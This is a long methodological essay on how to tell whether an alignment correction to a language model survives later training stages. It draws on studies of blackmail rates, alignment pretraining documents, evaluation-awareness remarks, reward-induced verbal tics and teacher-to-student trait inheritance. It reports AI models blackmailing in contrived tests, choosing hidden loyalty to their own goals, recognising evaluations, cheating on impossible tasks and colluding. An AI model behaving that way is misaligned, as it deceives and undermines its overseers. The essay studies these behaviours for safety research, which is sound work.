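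An invented example gives the blackmail rate after RL for each of the four combinations. A developer could measure all of them by saving every attempt from each arm and replaying those attempts to a fresh copy of the other arm's model.

| | Trained on the corrected model's attempts | Trained on the uncorrected model's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model | 4% | 14% |
| Uncorrected model | 16% | 20% |

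The total effect is a reduction of 16 points, from 20% to 4%. The fixed-data effect is a reduction of 12 points when both arms use the corrected model's attempts and 6 points when both use the uncorrected model's. Subtracting the fixed-data effect from the total effect does not reliably isolate the part that worked through the data, because the remainder is either 4 or 10 points depending on whose attempts both arms used. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) notes that the difference between the total effect and the controlled direct effect is generally not the indirect effect when the treatment and the intermediate variable interact.

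A developer deciding whether to run the corrective training before RL needs to know the total effect. The fixed-data effect is more useful to a developer who plans to train on a ready-made set of transcripts, or to a researcher who wants to know whether the change in the weights survives training on a given series of examples. A change can have a large total effect and almost no fixed-data effect if it mattered because it changed what the model practised during RL. A developer who then replaced RL with SFT on someone else's transcripts would lose most of the benefit.

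However, replaying one model's attempts to another changes RL, because the second model no longer learns from its own attempts. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on Atari games. Only one network in each pair played, and both learned from the record of its play, in the same order. The passive network, which did not play, generally failed to learn from data on which the active one succeeded.

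In a stricter version, they stopped training a network partway and made a copy, which then learned from games the frozen original continued to play. The copy started with the same weights, so its data came from the same policy it began with, yet its play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. They attribute this to a passive learner overrating moves that are rare in the data and being unable to correct the error by trying them. The problem may be milder for language models, because many RL methods for them do not estimate the value of every move, as these networks did.

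Language models provide similar evidence. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with less text. When the model kept generating new training examples, its answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. When it trained on a fixed set of examples with the same objective, its answers shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also warns that training on another policy's outputs can degrade learning. If only the changed or only the unchanged model trains on its own attempts, the comparison mixes the effect of the change with the disadvantage of learning from another model's attempts. Training both on a third model's attempts at least ensures that neither learns from its own.

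Attempts may also pass on traits that aren't visible in their content. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's outputs, although these contain no mention of it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. This raised the second model's preference for that animal by up to 19 points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

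How general subliminal learning is remains in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the low-rank training method. But if it does happen in RL, an uncorrected model trained on the corrected model's programming attempts might blackmail less, and nobody could tell why by reading those attempts.

### Pretraining on documents about good and bad AIs

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They used four main versions of the training data. The first was ordinary data, and the second was the same amount of data after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

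The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the team wrote synthetic documents about similar situations, averaging about 2,800 per scenario for each of the two actions. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. After pretraining, every model went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of responses.

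The team also trained models with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows the percentage of bad choices on the scenarios with matching documents, when the prompt tells the model it is an AI. Effects are percentage-point differences from the model trained on ordinary data.

| Training data | Before post-training | After post-training | Immediate effect | Retained effect | Retention ratio |
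|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 44.7% | 41.0% | – | – | – |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 | −9.6 | 0.70 |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 | −28.6 | 0.81 |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | −38.7 | −20.8 | 0.54 |
| Good AIs, at the end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | −43.8 | −26.6 | 0.61 |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 | −14.2 | – |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | +22.5 | +5.8 | 0.26 |
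| Bad AIs, at the end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | +28.8 | +6.5 | 0.23 |

Most of the benefit of the good examples survived when they appeared throughout training. The benefit also extended to the textbook scenarios, where the rate of bad choices after post-training was 9.6%, compared with 38.8% with ordinary data. The retention ratio depends on the prompt. With no system prompt after post-training, the model trained on ordinary data made fewer bad choices (34.9%), and the ratio for the same documents fell from 0.81 to 0.61.

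At first, the documents had the largest effect when they were added only at the end of training, so a developer who looked only at immediate effects would have chosen that timing. After post-training, the models trained on the documents throughout did slightly better. But these models had also trained on about eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so their advantage may come from the number of tokens rather than the timing.

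The most surprising result came from using documents about bad AIs throughout training. They made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it behaved much better than the model trained on ordinary data. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The formulas above separate the effect of the documents' topic from that of their direction, assuming the two directions have equal and opposite effects. With documents throughout training, the topic effect was −21.4 points and the direction effect −7.2. With documents in midtraining only, the topic effect was −7.5 and the direction effect −13.3. So even in this study, a good part of the benefit seems to have come from training on any text about AI safety, or just from extra synthetic text. The study had no arm with neutral synthetic documents to tell these apart.

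Lost ability probably does not explain the low rates of bad choices. The models trained on good examples averaged 45% to 47% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary data. But lost ability would push the rate of bad choices towards 50%, and their rates were far below that.

The post-training included more than 100,000 safety examples, mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the synthetic documents were about deception and power-seeking. The team thinks this mismatch explains why the models trained on good examples got slightly worse during post-training.

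The team then added a stage closer to the stripped kind, with about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All four main models generally stayed at the level they had reached after post-training. In a third test, the team fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which often makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. This misbehavior appeared in all four arms, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against it.

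Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary SFT greatly reduced the effect of their animal documents, and they suggest this happened because they had trained on the documents after instruction tuning. That cannot be the whole explanation, since they describe the models in that experiment as starting from a base model. The studies also differ in model size, number of documents and trait, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

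*Alignment Pretraining* has two large limitations. The team could afford only one training run per model, at about $35,000 each, and used no RL in post-training.

### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) filled the second gap. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained the first on about 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, or 340 million tokens, and the second on as many documents about badly behaved AIs. The third skipped this step. OpenAI mixed no other data into the documents.

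All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training because it might have strengthened or counteracted the effect of the documents. After this training, the three did not differ significantly on graduate-level science questions or competitive programming problems.

On the multiple-choice scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the arm with good examples scored best, the arm with no documents came second, and the arm with bad examples scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios, which are less like the documents. All three arms scored much higher than the original models, so there was less room for a difference. During RL, the arm with bad examples improved and then got worse, while the scores of the other two arms stayed level or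 fell slightly.

OpenAI then ran seven chat-based tests that were less similar to the documents. They included tests of deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and behavior in a blackmail scenario. The two document arms scored about the same on five tests. The arm with good examples did better on blackmail, and the arm with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

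Both document arms did at least as well as the arm without documents on all seven tests, and substantially better on those same two. The direction effect was close to zero on most chat tests, and the topic effect was zero or positive. OpenAI tentatively suggests that the documents made alignment failures more salient, so the models learned good behaviour more efficiently during RL.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL, although OpenAI had removed the safety training. A training stage can still change a trait after the related data has been removed. Without the third arm, it would have been easy to attribute this improvement to the documents.

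The last tests were agentic, meaning the model acted over several steps with tools. Some came from a suite that checks whether models secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others gave the model impossible programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The arm with good examples did best on the two tests about falsified logs and collusion between agents, and worst on one about checking a long document. The three arms' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

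### Two readings of the same results

OpenAI called these early negative results and concluded that the documents had not meaningfully improved the model's alignment. The original study's team was more positive. It stressed that the differences on the multiple-choice scenarios had lasted through far more RL than it could have run, that the documents also helped in chat, especially early in RL, and that general ability had not suffered. It also pointed to gains on the few agentic tests that resembled its documents. The team had put the documents together in about three days and expected to improve them.

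The two teams partly agree. The original team accepted that, in most settings, bad examples had helped as much as good ones, and took this as evidence that the documents mainly drew the model's attention to alignment instead of giving it a good character. OpenAI remained keen on shaping a model before RL and listed other kinds of documents to try.

OpenAI and the original team differ mainly over which tests count. OpenAI wanted to know whether the method would make a product safer, so it gave most weight to chat and agentic tasks. The original team wanted to know whether anything learned before post-training could survive heavy RL, and one clear case is enough to show that. The multiple-choice results support the original team. OpenAI wrote in its summary that effects on tests close to the training documents tend to disappear after reasoning training, but this is hard to reconcile with the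 clear ordering of the three arms it later reported.

The agentic results do not show that RL erased an effect of the documents, because the documents may never have affected agentic behaviour. To show erasure, OpenAI would have needed to find a difference between the arms on agentic tasks before RL, but a base model that has only read documents cannot carry out those tasks. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the documents never affected agentic behaviour, a developer needs documents or demonstrations that are closer to agentic tasks. If RL removed the effect, the developer might do better to repeat the training after RL or mix it into the RL stage.

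The gains in chat might come from the subject of the documents, as both sides believe, or from any long training on synthetic prose between pretraining and RL. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, because the arm without documents had 340 million fewer tokens of training than the other two, and no arm was trained on neutral documents. Adding an arm trained on stories by the same writers about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help distinguish the two explanations. If that arm did as well on the blackmail test as the arm with bad examples, salience would be the wrong explanation.

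If an arm trained on documents about another subject did no better than the arm without documents, that would show that the subject matters, but not why. OpenAI raises the possibility that documents about AI safety teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it. In that case, both good and bad examples would raise the model's scores without improving its behaviour in use.

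## Isolating what a single later stage did

Comparing changed and unchanged models at the end of a pipeline shows only the combined effect of all the stages after the change. If a developer's corrected model goes through SFT, DPO and RL and then starts to blackmail again, the developer needs to know which of the three stages to alter. Without running every branch, the developer can compare the checkpoints before and after a stage, skip the stage, replace it with a neutral one, reorder the stages, or copy one stage's weight changes into another model. These methods can give different results for the same stage because each compares the model with a different alternative.

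### Checkpoints on either side of a stage

The method that takes the least compute is to test saved checkpoints from before and after the stage. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used it in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* to find when Olmo 3 acquired a habit of remarking in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, sampled eight answers to each, and had another model flag the remarks. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's reasoning contained such a remark. SFT raised the rate, DPO cut it sharply, and RL raised it again, by about half on average between the first and last RL checkpoints they tested.

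Someone reading the training data would not have predicted all of this. On safety prompts that the SFT and DPO data share, 21% of the SFT answers contained such remarks, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the DPO data and 1.6% of the rejected ones. DPO discouraged the habit even though the remarks were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that this happened because most of the preferred answers contained no remark at all.

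Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage assumes that the test measures the same thing in both, which is doubtful when the earlier model cannot yet hold a conversation. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared a midtrained Olmo 3 model with a version that had also received a short round of SFT. They looked at seven behaviours, including politically liberal answers, heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 14.5% of the time. When they counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the gap between the two models disappeared for some behaviours. For those, SFT had mostly taught the model to answer as an assistant, and the behaviour came with that role. Substantial gaps remained for bold type, refusals and validating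 feelings.

The comparison also measures the stage's effect from only one starting point. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later stage was on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model scores every token. A 4-billion-parameter base model rose about 10 points during this stage, to near 29% on mathematics and science tests. A copy first trained with RL fell from 38.5% to 28.4% under the same teacher. Whether the stage looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on the model it starts from. RL had put the second model almost 20 points ahead of the base model, and distillation erased that lead.

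### Leaving a stage out

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the score of the finished model minus the score of a model that skipped the stage and went through all the others:

effect of stage S = Y(all stages) − Y(all stages except S)

This definition includes whatever later stages did to the stage's result, and it suits a developer who is thinking of dropping the stage. It assumes that the rest of the pipeline still works without the stage, which is often less of a problem than one might expect. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and found that it often matched SFT followed by RL. Where it did, this definition would give SFT almost no credit for the result, even if SFT achieved a lot on its own.

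Suppose a developer can add SFT on safe conduct, RL on safe conduct, or both to a model's training, and measures the blackmail rate at the end.

| | Without safety RL | With safety RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety SFT | 40% | 12% |
| With safety SFT | 10% | 8% |

Dropping RL from the full pipeline raises the rate by 2 points and dropping SFT raises it by 4, for a total of 6. Adding RL alone to a pipeline with neither stage lowers the rate by 28 points and adding SFT alone lowers it by 30, for a total of 58. Neither total matches the 32-point reduction from using both stages, because either stage alone produces most of that reduction.

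Game theorists divide credit in such cases with the Shapley value, which averages a stage's contribution over every order in which the stages could be added. Here it gives RL 15 points and SFT 17, which add up to 32. But dropping RL would raise the rate by 2 points if SFT stayed and by 28 if SFT had already been dropped, so no developer would see a 15-point rise.

Stages can also depend on each other. If SFT has to introduce a behaviour before RL can strengthen it, leaving out either stage removes the whole effect, so this comparison attributes the whole effect to each stage.

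Because retraining takes a lot of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of skipping a stage from a record of the original run. They calculate, to a first approximation, how later steps would have passed on the weight change made at each step. They then check the estimates by retraining without the stage. Across test examples, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.55 to 0.84 for an image model trained on faces, and 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that classified toxic comments. A high correlation means that the method identifies which examples a stage helped, but its estimates of how much the stage helped them could still be wrong.

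The estimate for several stages is the sum of the estimates for each, so it leaves out interactions like the one in the blackmail table. Even if it got both single-stage effects right, it would predict that dropping both stages raises the rate by 6 points, when the actual increase is 32. Zhang and colleagues' error bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage begins, so a targeted change made before a long post-training run is among the hardest to assess this way.

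### Putting something else in its place

Leaving a stage out also shortens training, so researchers may prefer to replace it with another stage of equal length. The result then depends on the replacement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, with the same total computation, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. Midtraining was therefore a better use of that computation than more RL, but the comparison does not measure how much midtraining would add to a fixed amount of RL.

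Substitute data that looks neutral may still produce the behaviour being studied. Rosser and Lee replaced Olmo's broad SFT data with coding problems alone, and in another run with reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared anyway, including liberal answers and a habit of presenting both sides. Refusal did not increase until they added the examples that most resembled refusals. A developer who used coding problems as a placebo would therefore conclude correctly that the examples about refusal matter, but wrongly that SFT does not affect political lean, when almost any SFT produces it.

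Balanced data can have a strong effect too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. They first gave eleven copies of a model political preferences ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT, with equal numbers of answers from each side, made all of them roughly even. DPO on an equally balanced set instead left them close to the preferences they had after the first round.

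### Changing the order and transplanting weights

Liu and colleagues also reversed the order of DPO and GRPO, a common RL method that samples several answers to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. All their models tended to exaggerate any imbalance of opinion in the data. The models did so least when GRPO followed DPO, and much more when DPO came last. Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters, but only the final stage in these runs used unbalanced data, so reversing the order also changed which method trained on the imbalance.

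Liu and colleagues also ran a pipeline that went straight from SFT to GRPO. Comparing it with the pipeline that had DPO before GRPO isolates the effect of DPO better, because both end with GRPO on the same unbalanced data and differ only in the balanced DPO stage. The pipeline with DPO exaggerated less. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all alike, which leaves GRPO little to reward or discourage. Changing the order of the stages can reveal an interaction like this but cannot rule one out. In the invented blackmail example, both orders might end at 8% even though the two stages overlap heavily.

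The last method is to graft a stage's weight change onto a second model, as described earlier. If the second model then shows the behaviour, the weight change was enough to produce it there. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the weight change from Llama 3.0 8B's post-training to the Llama 3.1 base model. Accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Llama 3.1's own post-trained version. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose only from 19.3% to 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for the post-trained Llama 3.1.

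Transplants rely on the same weight change doing the same thing in both models. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning several checkpoints of Olmo 2 on the same mathematics data and adding the weight changes from one checkpoint to another. A midtrained checkpoint scored 64.5% on school mathematics problems. Adding the change learned by fine-tuning a checkpoint from the end of pretraining raised this to 68.6%, but adding the change learned from an early pretraining checkpoint cut it to 27.5%. The failed transplant is therefore weak evidence of how much the fine-tuning helped the model it was done on.

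### Gemini without its later stages

For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied SFT on Gemini's data mixture to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It then compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL and other stages. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat. The team also used automatic raters to look for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved similarly in all these comparisons.

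The later stages therefore changed these measures little in models that had already had SFT. Google DeepMind concludes that SFT is a good place to intervene in Gemini, but does not extend the finding to other model families or future versions. The team tested only models with SFT, which correspond to the bottom row of the blackmail table. RL might have produced similar behaviour in a model without SFT, just as it lowers the blackmail rate from 40% to 12% in the table's invented figures.

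The experiment also had no arm without SFT, so it cannot separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. The post credits both in its text but only SFT in its title. One reader asked for the missing comparison. Another suggested that Google's safety RL might be weak, in which case the result would not apply to a company whose RL changes the model more.

A small difference between the SFT-only and final models can also hide larger changes in between. In Olmo 3, DPO lowered the rate of remarks about evaluation and RL raised it again. Testing only the SFT-only and final models would have shown just the net change.

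### Traits inherited from a teacher

Rosser and Lee tested whether an unwanted trait can be removed by deleting the SFT examples that teach it. They took 25,000 examples from Olmo's SFT data, used several methods to rank them by their likely contribution to each behaviour, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% judged most responsible did not make the model use the phrase less.

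The ranking methods did have some use. In a separate check, Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model acting as judge picked out almost all the bad advice, and removing the examples it picked brought the rate to zero. Filtering worked there because one known set of examples had caused the behaviour.

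Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up from the same month as the Gemini comparison, examined the teacher, the model that wrote the SFT answers. The team studied three Gemini traits: blackmailing in a contrived test, disbelieving that the year is 2026, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, collected answers from different teachers, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each teacher's answers.

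The student doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers or on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and then varied little between teachers.

The team next changed the answers to only some of the prompts. For 734 prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's original answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion about dates. Using Olmo's answers for the 734 prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But when the team deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the confusion hardly changed. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

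Deleting and replacing data gave different results for the same reason that leaving out a stage can differ from replacing it. After a deletion, the model still trains on thousands of answers from the same teacher and can learn from them how that teacher would have handled the missing cases, whereas replacement answers train it to do something else in those cases. The team is not sure whether the model learns the teacher's whole character or just generalises from milder examples of the trait.

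It is harder to tell which stage caused a trait when a model's SFT data came from another model, called a teacher. Suppose a teacher acquires a habit through RL, and its answers are then used as SFT data for a new model. The new model's checkpoints will show the habit appearing during SFT, and leaving out the new model's RL stage will not change the habit. Both results are correct, but the habit originally came from the teacher's RL. If Gemini's SFT data came from a teacher that had been through RL, the June comparison could not show how much that earlier RL contributed.

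There is good evidence for such inheritance. When Acikgoz and colleagues gave a teacher extra RL, its students' gains followed the teacher's and levelled off when the teacher stopped improving. Liu and colleagues found that students acquired a teacher's political and social preferences from training tasks that contained no explicit opinion questions. DeepSeek-R1 had been through heavy RL before it wrote the Olmo SFT answers of which 21% contained a remark about a possible evaluation. Some apparent effects of Olmo's SFT stage may therefore come from DeepSeek-R1's training. One way to check would be to compare students trained on a teacher's answers from before and after its RL.

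### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that may have passed between generations in this way. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere.

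The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI then compared answers the model had produced during RL that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI also tracked how often the model mentioned them during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

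Together these findings are convincing evidence that the reward was a cause of the habit. But they come from comparing outputs and following one training process over time, and the April account includes no run without the reward. Such a run would show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from other rewards or from earlier models' answers in the training data.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had given rise to the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, presumably because users no longer received the prompt that brought them out. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing them in GPT-5.5's SFT data. This fits the loop it describes, in which RL rewards a tic, the model's answers repeat it, and some of those answers become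 training data.

It is less clear that the habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures outlived the reward that caused it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its own RL may still have used the reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. That instruction can suppress the habit but doesn't change the weights.

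### Comparisons within one run

When a developer can't repeat a run, it may still be possible to find a comparison inside it. Lesci and colleagues did this for memorisation by comparing texts that a model had trained on with texts held back from training. Their estimate is a difference-in-differences:

effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (held-out texts after − held-out texts before)

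Each term is the model's average score for predicting those texts. If the score rises by 0.5 on the trained texts and by 0.3 on the held-out ones, training on the first group accounts for 0.2 of the rise, and the other 0.3 is general improvement.

The parallel-trends assumption here is that the model would have improved equally on the trained and held-out texts if it had not been trained on the trained ones. Random assignment of texts makes this likely, but it could fail if, for example, the trained texts were mostly code, the held-out ones were mostly news, and the model was improving faster at code. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which would be false if near-copies of the text appeared earlier in the data.

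Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the first pass through the data of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used about 14,300 trained texts and 2,000 held-out ones. The models had memorized every group of texts to some degree just after training on it, but for many groups no statistically significant trace remained at the end of the pass. On average, the remaining effect levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The texts trained on last left the strongest traces, probably because the learning rate was low by then and later updates overwrote less.

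*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) puts many experiments into a single pretraining run instead of using a separate run for each. This works if each experiment's outcome has the same distribution whether or not the others are present, and the paper proposes testing for common violations by continuing to train an existing model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that this independence is doubtful in any single run, because all the texts share one set of weights, and training on one can change how the model handles another.

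A developer could use the same design to test a targeted change. It could write 100 false facts, train the model on documents about a random 50, and test the model's belief in all 100 before and after each later stage. Both groups of facts go through the same stages in the same model, so the difference in belief between them estimates how much of the implanted belief remains. The design only works for changes that can be split into separate parts, so it cannot test a general disposition against blackmail. It also does not show what a later stage did to the model as a whole, because it does not include a model that skipped that stage.

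### Cost, overlap and secrecy

Even a short pipeline has too many variants to test. Five optional stages give 32 combinations, before counting different orders or repeated runs. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were fairly small but still too expensive to train more than once each. Researchers therefore often work with reduced versions. Rosser and Lee used 1% of Olmo's SFT data and a LoRA adapter, and their results may not carry over to the full stage. The estimates by Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining, but it is still unclear whether they can work for very large models. They also require a record of the weights and the optimiser's internal state during training, which developers may not have kept.

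Stages also overlap in content. Olmo 3's developers built part of its SFT data from Tulu 3, an older instruction dataset that was already in the midtraining data. Deleting examples from the SFT data therefore leaves related examples in the midtraining data. When Rosser and Lee repeated two of their filtering experiments on a checkpoint from before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better.

Comparing two released models rarely isolates the effect of one training stage, because developers may also change the data and settings. One reader asked whether the SFT-only Geminis had used the same data and settings as the production models did at that point. If not, the differences could have hidden an effect of the later stages or made it look as if there was one. Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 are a rare exception because, according to their documentation, they share all their training data and differ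 only in about three more weeks of RL. Remarks about evaluation nearly doubled during those weeks.

Outsiders also lack access to much of the evidence. The Olmo developers published their SFT and DPO data but not the answers the model produced during RL, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not examine what that stage had reinforced. With closed models, outsiders usually have neither the training data nor the intermediate checkpoints. ChatGPT users noticed the goblins, but finding the reward behind them required access to OpenAI's training records.

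## How much evidence a claim about persistence needs

Even a well-designed comparison can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose that after the programming stage the corrected model blackmails in 12% of test scenarios and the unchanged model in 18%. This 6-point gap could appear even if none of the correction's effect remained. The test may happen to include scenarios in which the corrected model is less likely to blackmail. The two training runs may also differ by chance, because runs with identical settings still use different seeds, the random starting values that determine things like the order of the examples.

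### Questions and runs

More test questions reduce only the error that comes from the choice of questions. A model that gets about half its answers right has a 95% interval of roughly ±16 points on a test of 36 questions, ±10 on 100 and ±3 on 1,000. In *What Broke & Why*, a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions scored 55.6% on 500. But a larger test still measures only one trained model. The developer wants to know what the corrective training does whenever someone runs it, and finding that out requires more training runs.

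If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each arm has n seeds, then the difference between the two arms' averages has

standard error = σ √(2/n)

If the standard deviation across seeds (σ) is 5 points, then with 5 seeds per arm the difference between arms has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of about ±7.3. A measured gap of 6 points would be compatible with a retained effect of 13 points, or with a slight effect in the wrong direction. With 20 seeds per arm, the interval narrows to about ±3.2, and the same gap would clearly differ from zero.

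These intervals leave out the error from the questions. To include it, let s be the standard deviation, across questions, of the gap between the arms, and m the number of questions:

standard error² = 2σ²/n + s²/m

If s is 40 points and the test has 400 questions, the standard error with 5 seeds rises from 3.2 to 3.7 points. A hundred times as many questions would only lower it back to 3.2, whereas 20 seeds with the original 400 questions would lower it to 2.5.

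Showing that an effect has shrunk takes more runs than showing that some of it remains, because the immediate effect is noisy too. With a placebo arm, the loss is calculated from four scores, all of which vary from run to run. If they vary independently, the 95% interval for the loss is about ±9.5 points with 5 seeds, compared with ±7.3 for the retained effect.

### How much training runs vary

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training twice with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual interval for a test of that size, which reflects only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. For weeks they had been interpreting differences between single runs that were all smaller than the 7.7-point range between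 seeds, so they dropped five conclusions.

Other studies found much less variation. In *PRIOR* (2026), researchers trained a model that reads images on one of two SFT datasets and then applied the same RL, with three seeds per dataset. Average accuracy over five tests had a standard deviation of 0.19 points with one dataset and 1.08 with the other. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for two RL methods, on an average of 14 tests.

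Averaging over many tests cancels some of the noise. In *PRIOR*, the arm with a standard deviation of 1.08 points overall had a standard deviation of 3.36 points on a single test. Researchers usually measure a targeted change with a few narrow tests, so they should expect variation closer to the higher figure. Variation also depends on the behaviour being measured. In the Greek experiment, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the model kept reasoning in Greek in all three runs. That measure was stable partly because it was at its ceiling, but a single run is still better evidence about a habit like this than about accuracy.

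The number of seeds needed to detect an effect of size Δ, with an 80% chance of success, is roughly

n ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

*What Broke & Why* calculates that, with a σ of 5 points, each arm needs 16 seeds to detect an effect of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Reducing σ helps as much as adding runs. One of the book's comparisons needed 56 seeds in the ordinary 16-bit number format but only about 7 with weights compressed to 4 bits, because the 4-bit runs varied about a third as much. But the result would apply to the compressed model, which may not be the one the developer wants to release.

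A few runs give a poor estimate of σ, which makes it hard to plan the number of seeds. For the three Greek runs, the 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect. The same formula gives 3 seeds at the low end of that interval and about 400 at the high end. Borrowing an estimate from another experiment is also risky. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the number of seeds needed to detect one effect fell from five in the 460-hour setting to one in the 960-hour setting.

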